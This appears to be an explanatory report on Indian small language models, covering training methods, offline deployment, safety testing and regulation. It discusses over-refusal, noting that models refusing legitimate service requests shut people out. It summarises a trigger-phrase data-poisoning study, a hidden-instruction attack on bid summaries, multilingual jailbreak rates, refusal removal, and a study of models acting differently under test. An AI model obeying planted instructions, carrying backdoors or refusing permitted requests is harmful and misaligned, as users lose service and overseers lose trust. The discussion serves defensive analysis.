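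This matters less in engineering than in general conversation. Data sheets and manuals list material strengths, tolerances and maintenance intervals, and an engineer should take them from there rather than from the model. The model mainly has to choose the right formula, convert the units and write a short program. A manufacturer can also run a small model on the same workstation as its simulation software, so it doesn't have to send an unreleased design to a cloud company.

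Small models also take less computation to train. ZenteiQ has a fixed allocation of computing time, according to Sugue, and Dhir would have used much less of it than a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

### How developers strengthen small models

One method is to choose the training text carefully. In 2023 Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and artificial textbooks. It solved about half of the HumanEval programming problems, more than some models ten times its size.

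Developers can also have a model write practice problems, which works best when software can check the answers. For example, a program could pick a wall's thickness and material at random, compute the heat flow with a solver, and keep only the model's solutions that reach the same number. The small model would then train on thousands of correct solutions to problems that aren't in any textbook.

Distillation transfers what a larger model has learned. In its simplest form, the small model trains on text that the larger one has written. A richer version compares their probabilities for every possible next token v:

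loss = sum of p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v)) over all tokens v

Here p is the large model's probability and q is the small model's. After "heat flows from the hot side to the", the large model might give "cold" a probability of 0.8 and "cooler" 0.15. Distillation trains the small model to match both probabilities, while ordinary training on a sentence that ends in "cold" lowers the probability of "cooler", even though "cooler" would also be correct.

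The small model still struggles to recover from its own mistakes, because the large model's text contains few examples of doing so. In *on-policy* distillation, the small model writes the answer and the large one supplies its probabilities at each step, including after errors. The Chinese developer OpenBMB trained MiniCPM5-2B using this method with 16 expert models, along with reinforcement learning (Cornelißen, 2026, *MiniCPM5-2B*).

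ZenteiQ relies heavily on synthetic data for its scientific models, and Sugue's account of the process covers these steps:

1. Software takes scientific documents and lists of topics and expands them into problems with several steps.
2. Language models write candidate solutions, including the reasoning.
3. The system scores the solutions and runs further checks on them.
4. The solutions that pass go into pre-training, together with scientific literature and simulation data.

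Sugue does not name the models in step 2. If they are larger than the ones ZenteiQ is training, this is also the simple form of distillation. Automated checking with numerical solvers belongs to the next stage of the project, so for now the scores probably come from another language model, which can give a high score to a derivation that looks right but contains a wrong sign.

ZenteiQ recently made this process four times as fast. Its prompts shared 70 to 80 percent of their instructions, but the old system sent them to its chips in rotation, which made many chips process the same instructions again. The new system gives priority to chips that already have the shared text in memory and have room for more work. Output rose from 1.47 billion to 5.97 billion tokens a day per 1,000 chips.

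Even the higher figure works out at a surprisingly low 69 tokens a second per chip, hardly more than a good phone might get from Dhir 2B. The models generating the solutions may be very large, or the average may include chips that were idle or doing other work. At this rate, 1,000 chips would need 168 days to generate a trillion tokens, before discarding any rejected solutions, so synthetic text is probably a small part of the training data unless ZenteiQ has many thousands of chips.

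Sugue's article doesn't mention Dhir. ZenteiQ may well have used some of the same data for it, but the synthetic data alone isn't evidence that Dhir is good at science.

Two datasets on Hugging Face may show how ZenteiQ fine-tuned Dhir. ZenteiQ's science project was called BrahmAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. A Hugging Face account named BrahmAI, which also describes its field as AI for science and engineering, has published two versions of Tulu 3, an American collection of example questions and answers. The name of one version suggests that it is a translation. The account doesn't mention ZenteiQ, so the connection is only probable. If ZenteiQ fine-tuned Dhir on this data, the model learned to follow instructions in Indian languages largely from translated American examples. According to Makhana Mornings, ZenteiQ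 evaluated instruction following only in English, so the results wouldn't show whether this worked.

### Dhir and its rivals

The launch coverage contains no test scores for either Dhir model, so their quality is harder to compare than their features. ZenteiQ promised to release evaluation tools along with the weights, which should let outsiders produce scores.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | What sets it apart |
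|---|---|---|---|
| Dhir 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | About 2 and 5 billion | Trained from scratch for English and 10 Indian languages; text only |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 2.5 billion | English and Chinese; reads up to 131,072 tokens; OpenBMB also published training data |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Google | About 2 billion "effective" | Over 140 languages; accepts images and sound |
| Dhee-NxtGen-Qwen3-Indic | DheeYantra and NxtGen | 4 billion | 14 Indian languages; adapted from Qwen3-4B |
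| K2 Horizon 3.7B | MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi | 3.7 billion | For phones; MBZUAI also published the code and training data |
| Bonsai 2 2B and 4B | PrismML | 2 and 4 billion | Adapted from Qwen3.5, with much stronger compression |

According to Cornelißen, MiniCPM5-2B averages 53.9 points on 34 tests, compared with 51.1 for the best rival in OpenBMB's comparison. It is probably better than Dhir 2B at mathematics and code in English, since OpenBMB trained it intensively for both. But OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B* lists only English and Chinese as the model's languages, so it is a poor choice for a clerk who works in Odia.

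Gemma 4 E2B is a more serious competitor. It handles text and images, and the small Gemma models also accept sound, according to Qualcomm's *Gemma-4-E2B-it*. An engineer could photograph a gauge and ask about it, which is impossible with Dhir. Dhir's advantage is probably its size. Singkul found that Thai and English text never uses some of the vocabulary data in a phone version of Gemma 4. That unused data is larger than Dhir's whole compressed file.

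K2 Horizon weakens openness as a selling point for Dhir. Its weights have the same Apache 2.0 licence as Dhir's, according to tbreak, and researchers can also inspect what went into the model. Dhir is also not the smallest option. The Bonsai models from PrismML (2026) are ternary, which means that each parameter is −1, 0 or 1 and takes up about 1.6 bits. Two billion such parameters need about 0.4 gigabytes, a third of the size of Dhir 2B's file.

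The fairest test would compare Dhir with Gemma 4 E2B on MILU and XQuAD-IN, the Indian-language benchmarks that Soket AI used for EKA-1. If Dhir loses on both, there will be little reason to choose it except on a device with very little memory.

### An example: cooling a scooter battery

ZenteiQ's engineering work has focused on thermal analysis, including of batteries, according to Startuppedia. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an electric scooter's battery will stay below its 60 °C limit when the air is at 40 °C. The pack has 80 cells, each with a resistance of 0.02 ohms and carrying 5 amperes. Its outer surface is 0.25 square metres and loses about 10 watts per square metre for every degree that the pack is warmer than the air.

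With these numbers in the prompt, the calculation is short:

heat = 80 × 5² × 0.02 = 40 watts

temperature rise = 40 ÷ (10 × 0.25) = 16 °C

The pack settles at 56 °C, just under the limit. A good 2-billion-parameter model should be able to do this calculation alone, write a small program that repeats it for other currents, and explain the result in Hindi.

A steep hill makes the problem harder. If the current doubles, the heat quadruples to 160 watts, while the pack still loses 40 watts to the air. Warming the pack by one degree takes about 4,000 joules, so it heats up by (160 − 40) ÷ 4,000 = 0.03 °C a second and reaches 60 °C in a little over two minutes. A small model could easily leave out the heat that escapes, or double the heat instead of quadrupling it. The model has to combine several simple formulas correctly, and Dhir 5B might do this better than Dhir 2B.

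Both calculations treat the pack as if it had one temperature. In reality the cells in the middle are hotter than those at the edge, and the hottest cell is the one that fails first. To find its temperature, the engineer needs to solve the heat equation:

ρc × ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) + q

The left side is the rate at which each point in the pack stores heat, given its density ρ and heat capacity c. The right side is the heat that flows in from neighbouring points, which depends on the conductivity k, plus the heat q that the cells generate at that point. A numerical solver divides the pack into perhaps a million small pieces and updates every piece's temperature at each time step.

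A language model can't sensibly do this by writing out numbers. At five tokens per temperature, a single update would take five million tokens, or more than 22 hours at 62 tokens a second. The model should write the solver's input file, start the solver and read the result. Models of this size can learn to call other programs. However, *dhee pravega*, the Hugging Face description of a small model that calls tools in 13 Indian languages, recommends the model for short exchanges and warns against using it for general reasoning. The launch coverage doesn't mention training Dhir to use tools.

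ZenteiQ used to advertise an "intelligent surrogate", which is another way to save time. A surrogate learns from thousands of finished simulations and then predicts the temperatures without solving the equation again. Polymathic AI's Walrus does something similar for fluids, from merging stars to moving bacteria, according to Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026). Dhir only processes text, so it can't replace a solver or a surrogate, but it could help an engineer use one.

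The engineer would still need a larger model, or an experienced colleague, to judge whether the simulation is realistic. The solver will produce a precise temperature even if the input file leaves out the thin layer of air between the cells and the case, which blocks much of the heat. Spotting the omission takes broad knowledge of how real batteries differ from the equations, which is hard to fit into 2 billion parameters. ZenteiQ wants its scientific models to interpret simulation results, according to Sugue, so the company may intend the 9- and 35-billion-parameter models for this.

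## Can the models run offline for defence and government?

All of the November models can run offline, most of them on hardware an ordinary office could afford. There is much less evidence that defence or government bodies are using them this way. Anyone can download EKA-1 or Dhir and run it on a disconnected machine, but a ministry that wanted Chariot-1 would have to ask Chariot for it, because the company has not announced a download.

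### What an air-gapped installation contains

To install EKA-1 on an air-gapped machine, cut off from outside networks, an administrator would go through roughly these steps:

1. On a connected computer, download the weights, the tokenizer and the serving software, with every library and driver that the software needs.
2. Scan the files for malware and compute a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Compare it with the developer's.
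3. Carry the files across on a disk, check the hashes again and load the model. Soket AI tested EKA-1 with vLLM and SGLang, which both run on the owner's machines.
4. Copy in the organisation's documents and build a search index. When someone asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and pastes them into the model's prompt.
5. Repeat the first three steps for every update.

The fourth step may well take the most work. Many government files are scans, so the office also needs offline software that can read printed Tamil or Odia.

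A private cloud is less isolated than an air-gapped system. It consists of servers reserved for one organisation, which staff reach over a network and which an outside company may maintain remotely. Data can still leave through a badly configured connection, and even software that runs locally may send data out. For example, vLLM sends harmless, anonymous usage statistics to its developers unless someone turns this off. An air gap would block these transmissions.

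Dhir can run on a phone without a network connection, and the company's chief executive, Sashikumar Ganesan, told IANS that users' data stays on the device. But the phone is usually online, and a keyboard app or backup service could copy what the user types. Dhir on a phone therefore suits a field officer with no signal better than an officer handling secrets.

People also use "air-gapped" loosely. In March 2025 UIDAI, the authority that runs India's Aadhaar identity system, engaged Sarvam AI to provide AI services on an air-gapped system in UIDAI's data centre. The services included automated voice conversations with residents, so the system presumably had some outside connection. UIDAI probably meant that residents' data would stay on its machines. A buyer should ask which outside connections an "air-gapped" system still has.

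### How much memory the models need

The memory for a model's parameters is easy to calculate:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Hardware that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 (26.3 billion) | 52.6 GB | 26.3 GB | 13.2 GB | An 80 GB H100 at 16 bits; a 32 GB graphics card at 8; a 24 GB card at 4 |
| Chariot-1 (10.7 billion) | 21.4 GB | 10.7 GB | 5.4 GB | A 24 GB graphics card at 16 bits; a laptop with 16 GB at 4 |
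| Dhir 5B | 10 GB | 5 GB | 2.5 GB | A 16 GB graphics card at 16 bits; a phone with 8 GB at 4 |
| Chariot-1 (1.7 billion) | 3.4 GB | 1.7 GB | 0.9 GB | Most recent phones at 4 bits |
| Chariot-1 (745 million) | 1.5 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.4 GB | Almost any recent phone at 4 bits |

Quantisation stores parameters in fewer bits by rounding them. Four bits allow 16 levels. If a group of 32 parameters ranges from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels can be 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.33 becomes 0.3. A 4-bit EKA-1 would take up nearly 15 gigabytes, including the spacing stored for each group.

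Compression may reduce the model's performance surprisingly little. Syzygy Research's *Majorana 1* is a compressed version of Inkling-2-Mini, which has 26.07 billion text parameters and is almost exactly as large as EKA-1. At 1.716 bits per parameter, the formula gives 5.59 gigabytes, the size Syzygy reports. Syzygy gave both versions 54 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts at each. The compressed model succeeded in 124 of 162 attempts (76.5 percent) and the original in 128 (79.0 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

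EKA-1 might not compress as well, especially for Indian languages. Researchers at the AI company Cohere found in 2024 that quantisation reduces performance more in languages with non-Latin scripts, and that human readers noticed much larger losses than automatic tests measured. An office that plans to use a 4-bit EKA-1 in Tamil should test the 4-bit version in Tamil.

CFi.CN reports that EKA-1 takes up 25 gigabytes and runs on a MacBook with an M3 chip. The size suggests an 8-bit version, which would take up 24.5 gigabytes, counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes. Apple sold the basic M3 with at most 24 gigabytes of memory, so the laptop probably had the more expensive M3 Pro or M3 Max.

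### Why the idle experts take up memory too

It is tempting to leave EKA-1's idle experts on disk, but they don't stay idle for long. If the router picked 6 of a layer's 128 experts at random each time, the share still unused after 100 tokens would be

(122 ÷ 128)¹⁰⁰ = 0.008

or less than 1 percent. Real routers aren't random, but Soket AI trained EKA-1's to spread tokens evenly, so a single paragraph probably uses most of the model. Fetching experts from disk as they come up is possible but slow. At 16 bits, the experts for one token amount to 2.2 gigabytes, which a fast disk needs about a third of a second to read.

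Main memory is a better place for EKA-1's experts, which take up about 48 of the model's 53 gigabytes. A small graphics card could hold the other five. A desktop computer that reads 80 gigabytes a second from main memory could then generate at most 36 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person, but the software would have to support EKA-1's unusual mix of layers on such a machine.

An office with several users would do better to run the 4-bit version of EKA-1 on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Because the model stores little about earlier text, the remaining memory should hold around 20 long conversations at once.

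### Who is using the models?

Indian businesses could already run AI models offline on their own machines, including Meta's Llama models in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS from August 2025. Krishnan overlooked these when arguing that air-gapped models would spread AI inside Indian businesses, an argument ANI reported on webindia123. Cost, a shortage of people who can run the servers, and poor results in Indian languages are more likely obstacles. The November models might improve the results in Indian languages.

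Soket AI is more cautious, saying EKA-1 "is being developed for use" in banking, cybersecurity, defence, information technology and legal services, according to Evertiq. These are the sectors where it hopes to find customers.

Pennant Technologies, which sells software to banks, has the most specific plans. According to its press release of 18 November, Pennant and Soket AI will jointly develop and evaluate Soket's models for use in document processing and debt collection. They also intend to build models for customer identity checks, compliance and fraud detection. The release doesn't name a bank that has agreed to use any of these. Pennant's $2 million was an investment in Soket AI, not a fee for using the model. Bajaj Finance, which invested alongside Pennant, could use EKA-1 itself, but the release mentions no plan to do so.

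Soket AI's work with unnamed defence and banking organisations is harder to judge because it could mean anything from a few meetings to a trial on real documents. Armed forces often keep their projects secret, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nothing is happening. CFi.CN reported on 1 December that the founder said no customer was paying yet, which is much stronger evidence that Soket AI has no substantial defence contract.

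The launch coverage of Dhir and Chariot-1 mentions no defence or government users. The Mission wants defence and government bodies to use Dhir, but neither the Mission nor ZenteiQ named one that had agreed to a trial.

### The rules behind the demand

In an internal circular on 29 January 2025, India's finance ministry advised its staff to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers and devices because they could endanger confidential government documents. It is unclear how strictly the ministry applies this advice almost two years later, or whether it would cover a model on the ministry's own servers, which wouldn't create the same risk.

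Older rules have a similar purpose. In 2022 the National Informatics Centre, which runs much of the government's computing, told officials not to store confidential files on outside services such as Google Drive. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required companies to store payment data only in India.

These rules create demand for control over data, but not necessarily for an Indian model or an air gap. A bank can keep its payment data in India while using an American model in a Mumbai data centre. India's data protection law is looser still, since it lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. In August 2025, a Reserve Bank committee recommended developing Indian models for finance, but the recommendation doesn't oblige any bank to buy one.

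### What isolation can and can't prevent

An air gap makes it much harder for data to leak out, and it stops a foreign supplier from switching the model off. Indian companies do face the second risk. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A model running on Nayara's own servers would have kept working.

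Running a model offline does not fix faults already in its weights. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About the same number worked for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. EKA-1's training data includes text from the open web, where anyone can plant documents, so Indian developers face this problem too.

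The office's own documents can also contain malicious instructions. For example, a company bidding for a government contract could hide a line of white text in its proposal, with an instruction for any AI system to rank the proposal first. A model that summarises the bids also reads the hidden line and may follow it. Without a network, the hidden text can't make the model send secrets to an outsider, but it can still distort the summary. If the model can use tools, as EKA-1 is meant to, it might also change or delete files. Read-only access would protect the files but wouldn't prevent a distorted summary.

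Insiders can also extract secrets from an offline system. If the search index doesn't enforce access permissions, a clerk can ask the assistant about a secret file and get an answer. The software has to check the clerk's permissions before it passes any text to the model. Every update also creates a risk of infection, because someone has to carry it across the air gap on a disk. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, could spread on USB sticks and probably got in that way.

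Running a model offline does not make its answers more accurate. On the Indian-language reading test XQuAD-IN, EKA-1 got about one question in seven wrong even though it was given the passage. For a factory assistant that answers from a maintenance manual, Makhana Mornings suggests a sensible trial of whether it finds the right passage, replies in the requested language and avoids inventing an answer when the manual doesn't contain one. A government office could run the same trial on its own rulebooks.

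The model's knowledge also goes out of date. Murder was section 302 of the Indian Penal Code for more than 160 years, but since July 2024 it has been section 103 of a new code. Most legal text online still uses the old number. A police station can correct this by adding the new code to the document index, but someone has to notice each such change and add the new text.

### Does the model have to be Indian?

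Any open-weight model can run on an air-gapped machine, and the developer can't take the files back once they've been downloaded. By this argument, an Indian ministry should pick the best model that fits its hardware. Today that probably wouldn't be EKA-1, which trails Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 on both of Soket AI's Indian-language tests. EKA-1 also has no published results for tool use yet, while Inkling-2-Mini does well on Terminal-Bench even after Syzygy's drastic compression.

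Britain is taking roughly this approach. On 2 December its government announced a £2 million contract with Doubleword for 18 months of access to open-weight models on British infrastructure, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026). A second contract, worth £3.1 million, pays the defence company Arondite to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without rebuilding the systems around them.

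The Pentagon's recent experience shows why being able to swap models matters. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on a fast-tracked migration away from a single supplier. Anthropic is an American company, so buying domestically doesn't protect a military from having to replace a model quickly.

The best argument for an Indian model concerns who chose the training data and what they might have put in it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that code from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had severe vulnerabilities in 19 percent of ordinary tests, but in 27 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training rather than sabotage. For the Indian army, which faces China across the Tibetan border, the risk is much the same either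 way. Running the model on a network cut off from the internet wouldn't help, because the model would still write the faulty code there.

An Indian supplier can also be easier to control. The government can vet its engineers, order a version trained on military vocabulary and demand fixes when the model fails. The government would still have a supplier if foreign companies stopped releasing their weights. These are good reasons to pay for Indian models even while foreign ones score higher.

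However, the government gets these benefits only if it can see how the developers built the models. Soket AI has released EKA-1's fine-tuned weights and tokenizer, but these aren't enough to check the 13-trillion-token training corpus for planted text. Part of that corpus is synthetic, and foreign models may well have written it. An Indian inspector could learn more about the training of K2 Horizon, the small model from Abu Dhabi with public training data, than about EKA-1's. The Mission could fix this without making anything public by requiring each company, as a condition of further funding, to deposit its training data, code and records with a government laboratory that defence buyers trust.

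## What safety tests and rules apply to the models?

No general law in India requires a developer to test a language model for safety before releasing it. Soket AI released EKA-1 without safety results, and the launch coverage of Chariot-1 and Dhir doesn't mention safety tests. The ministry has its own safety test suite for Indian languages, but its July pilot was tiny and covered five older models.

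### What the developers have published

Soket AI plans to add safety results to EKA-1's technical report after it finishes reinforcement learning. Those results will describe a later model than the one people have been downloading since about 1 December. The two could behave very differently, because reinforcement learning can have effects the developer didn't intend, as when Gnani.ai's Evon began answering Indian-language questions in English. People who keep using the December weights will have no safety results for them unless Soket AI tests those weights too.

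| | EKA-1 | Chariot-1 | Dhir 2B and 5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Results promised after reinforcement learning | No results at launch | No results at launch |
| Bias | General promises about data, no results | No results at launch | No results at launch |
| False answers | Accuracy tests, including reading in Indian languages | No results for text at launch | A warning that recall is weak without a document |
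| Training data | Types of source, and a sample of the text | No list of sources at launch | No list of sources at launch |

ZenteiQ's warning about Dhir is the most useful safety statement from any of the three companies because it covers what a buyer should not do with the model. Soket AI has disclosed the most about its data. With the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, it published 458 gigabytes of text on AIKosh as the *EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus v1* (2025). Its sources include news media, research publications, government releases and the open web. Each entry includes its source address, so an inspector can trace the text.

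Soket AI collected this text for its planned 120-billion-parameter model, but EKA-1 probably trained on it too. Unless the files are compressed, they hold perhaps 50 to 100 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of EKA-1's 13-trillion-token corpus. The description also includes promises of "bias-aware" datasets and safe deployment, but no measurements of either.

### Why English tests don't settle the matter

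Models learn to refuse harmful requests from examples, and for most models nearly all of those examples are in English. The training carries over only partly to other languages. In 2023 Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. It complied with under 1 percent of them in English, about 7 percent in Hindi and 13 percent in Bengali. It complied with 79 percent in at least one of Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. OpenAI has released much better models since, but a small company can easily repeat the mistake.

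*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested language models with identical prompts in 12 Indian languages and compared whether the responses were safe. The safety judgments agreed across languages for only 12.8 percent of prompts, and the share of safe responses varied by more than 17 percent between languages.

The 12.8 percent is less alarming than it looks. It can hardly mean agreement between two languages, since even random verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe" would agree half the time. It probably means agreement across all 12, which is a strict standard. If a model reached its usual verdict 84 percent of the time in each language, independently, the chance of the same verdict in all 12 would be about

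0.843¹² = 0.128

A model that behaves unusually in one of six languages is still a serious problem for a national helpline, but its behaviour isn't random.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from excessive caution. A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe when it is tested only on harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which examines whether models act differently in Indian languages when they are being tested, used 199 harmful English prompts that Claude Opus translated into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Native speakers checked a small sample of the translations. To account for excessive caution, the study used another 200 prompts in each language to measure how often the models refused unnecessarily.

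Translated tests still miss a lot. Yoo and colleagues found in 2025 that models handle the same content differently when a user mixes languages, as in Hinglish. Translated test prompts are usually in formal Hindi, but someone asking how to get into another person's bank account would more likely type in Latin letters, with irregular spelling and half the words in English.

The list of harms may also need to change. *IndicGuard* (2026) argues that religion, social hierarchy and community norms affect what counts as harmful, and that a Western scale often misses this. The researchers trained a guard model, a separate model that screens text for unsafe content. They report that it never blocked a safe request on XSTest, a test that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. This is encouraging, but a guard that blocked nothing would score the same on this measure.

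Bias can also appear in Indian languages when it doesn't appear in English. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I went to a movie yesterday with my friend". In Hindi, the verb shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman, so a model that translates the sentence has to choose a gender. If it always uses the masculine form for engineers and the feminine form for nurses, tests on the English sentences won't detect the bias.

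### The ministry's own tests

MeitY has built a suite for exactly these problems. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) runs on Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and has six parts:

- academic questions in English and 15 Indian languages
- stereotypes about caste, religion, region and other groups
- harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali
- "jailbreaks", in which a user spends three turns trying to talk the model out of a refusal
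- questions about public digital services, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the payment system UPI
- knowledge of Indian law, history, health policy and farming

The bias test is adapted from BBQ, an American test that has no questions about caste. A question in the adapted test might mention a Brahmin and a Dalit at an office and ask which of them works as the cleaner. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and picking the Dalit reflects a stereotype. The test then repeats the question with enough facts to settle it, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer.

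The questions about public services also test whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as writing a fake UPI fraud alert, and answers legitimate ones, such as how to enrol in Aadhaar. Refusing legitimate requests shuts people out of services they are entitled to, and harms rural, elderly and first-time users most.

In the pilot, all five models refused every direct harmful request. Results on public services ranged from 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1 14B to 100 percent for Gemma 2 27B and Sarvam-M. But each model got only five prompts per test. A model that refuses 55 percent of harmful requests would refuse five in a row about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ = 0.05). With five languages, five prompts also allow at most one per language, so the result is almost no evidence that models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages.

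DeepSeek scored one out of five on public services, while the leaders scored five out of five. This was the only statistically significant gap in the pilot (p = 0.048), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The test counts both helping fraudsters and refusing innocent questions as failures, so the score doesn't show which of these DeepSeek did.

The scoring also needs work. Llama 3.1 8B got none of five academic questions right in English but three of five in Gujarati, which suggests that the software failed to read some of its English answers. The same model judged the answers that keyword matching couldn't settle, although it had the lowest average score of the five models. The ministry recommends at least 50 samples per test before drawing firm conclusions, and has published the code and questions so that others can run the tests.

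### What Indian rules require

The ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. It set out seven principles, including fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint", and asked companies to publish transparency reports, handle complaints and follow existing law. The guidelines are voluntary, and the ministry decided that India didn't need a separate AI law at that stage.

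India once came close to a testing rule. On 1 March 2024 the ministry told online platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. Startups objected, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead.

The existing laws cover parts of the problem:

- **Data protection.** The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 limits what companies may do with personal data, but it exempts data that people have made public themselves. This leaves much of the text that developers collect from the web outside the law. On the timetable the government set in November 2025, most duties for companies begin only in May 2027.
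- **Synthetic content.** Since February 2026, platforms such as X and Instagram have had three hours to take down AI-generated content that a court or competent authority has flagged, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The rules cover audio, so they would apply to a cloned voice from a system like Chariot-1 if somebody posted it. They exclude accessibility improvements, which should protect an app that reads forms aloud to blind users.

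The content rules address harm only on platforms and only after it has happened, so they do little about a fake voice on an ordinary phone call. The government has also proposed labels that stay visible for as long as synthetic content is on screen, but these would not help someone listening to a voice call.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is meant to supply the technical expertise. It works through a network of universities and other partners. Under the guidelines, it researches risks, develops tests and advises on standards, but it can't block a release. The cabinet's plan for the Mission set aside Rs 20.46 crore for "safe and trusted AI", the part of the programme that includes the institute. That is 0.2 percent of the Mission's budget and about a ninth of the value of the computing time that the Mission reportedly gave Soket AI.

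There is no sign that Mission funding requires a company to test its model before release. If the contracts do require testing, they evidently don't require companies to publish the results first, since the ministry itself presented EKA-1 in November. The Mission would be well placed to add a testing requirement because it already supplies the computing time and led Soket AI's funding round.

That last role also calls for caution, because MeitY, through the Mission, chooses the companies, pays to train their models and invests in at least one of them. It also launches the models and is writing the rules that will apply to them. A bad safety result for EKA-1 would embarrass the ministry that commissioned the test, so it would be better for an outside laboratory to run the tests and publish the scores.

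### A law in preparation

The government changed its position on legislation in 2026. Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, said on 3 July that the time had probably come for a separate AI law, according to The Pioneer. Later that month, he asked for "a well-calibrated set of rules" with safeguards that wouldn't stifle innovation, in an interview carried by Prokerala (*India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

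On 8 October the minister, Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month and called safety its most important subject, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also expected industry to be mainly responsible for dealing with the risks. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

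The month passed without a paper. When a reporter asked about it at the Chariot-1 launch on 25 November, Krishnan said, "It's in the final stages," and added that the ministry would release it shortly, according to ANI's report on webindia123. The paper was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper links the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

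If the ministry is now rewriting the paper around models like those, the new version may hardly affect the November models. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability or computing power would exempt EKA-1, Chariot-1 and Dhir. Exempting them would be reasonable for cyberattack risks, but the rule would not cover the harms that small models can do in public services.

### How much should anyone worry?

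EKA-1 adds very little to the gravest dangers, such as help with weapons or sophisticated hacking, because anyone can already download Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer, which are stronger open models of the same size. Refusals also wouldn't stop a determined criminal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues largely switched off refusals in 13 open chat models by removing a single pattern from their internal calculations.

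Fraud is different because it depends more on fluency than on intelligence. A fake bank message is more convincing in good Odia than in bad English, and cheap models that write and speak Indian languages well make such messages easier to produce. *Inspect India Evals* puts UPI's traffic at more than 20 billion payments a month, so even a very low success rate would be profitable. Chariot can cut off customers who misuse its speech model as long as it keeps the model on its own servers, but Soket AI and ZenteiQ can't stop misuse of weights that people have already downloaded.

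Ordinary mistakes may well do more damage than either. EKA-1 gets about one in seven XQuAD-IN questions wrong. At that rate, a pension helpline answering 100,000 questions a month would give about 14,000 wrong answers. Bias would also spread further if many departments used the same model. Madva and colleagues describe how a job applicant can be rejected everywhere because all the companies screen applications with similar software. A citizen whose name or dialect EKA-1 handles badly could likewise be turned away by every department that uses it.

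### Release first or test first?

Thinking Machines Lab, the American company that makes the Inkling models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that open weights let many more people do safety work and inspect a developer's choices, but that a release cannot be undone. The company therefore tests its models before releasing them in stages, and chooses the most open option the evidence supports.

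The November launches illustrate the case for openness. EKA-1 came out without safety results, but outsiders can now run their own safety tests on it, which they can't yet do for Chariot-1.

Still, Soket AI could have both tested EKA-1 and released it openly. The full version of the ministry's suite has at least 825 questions. If EKA-1 wrote 2,000 tokens for each at 50 tokens a second, it would finish in about nine hours on one GPU, and the company had four weeks between the ministry's presentation and the release of the weights. Because EKA-1 is so far behind the leading models, the missing results probably did little harm when people downloaded it. They matter much more when a ministry or bank uses the model in a public service. A rule requiring tests at that point, in every language the service offers, would also cover the foreign models that compete with EKA-1.

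## How far do these models reduce India's dependence on foreign AI?

The November models give India several sets of weights that no foreign company can switch off. They do much less to reduce its dependence on the foreign chips that run them, or on the foreign AI services that most Indians use. The clearest example is EKA-1, which an Indian team trained with Indian public money, using 896 Nvidia H100 chips for the final run.

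### Chips and data centres

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The Mission's shared pool includes several kinds of chips, but they come from few countries. According to Analytics India Magazine, one provider, Cyfuture, offered chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which are all American companies. ZenteiQ trained Dhir on Google's chips. The factory that Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat won't make replacements for any of these chips soon, because it will use 28-nanometre and older processes, several generations behind the H100's.

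In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have limited India, like most countries, to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about three years. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, the same month the Mission's pool passed 34,000 chips.

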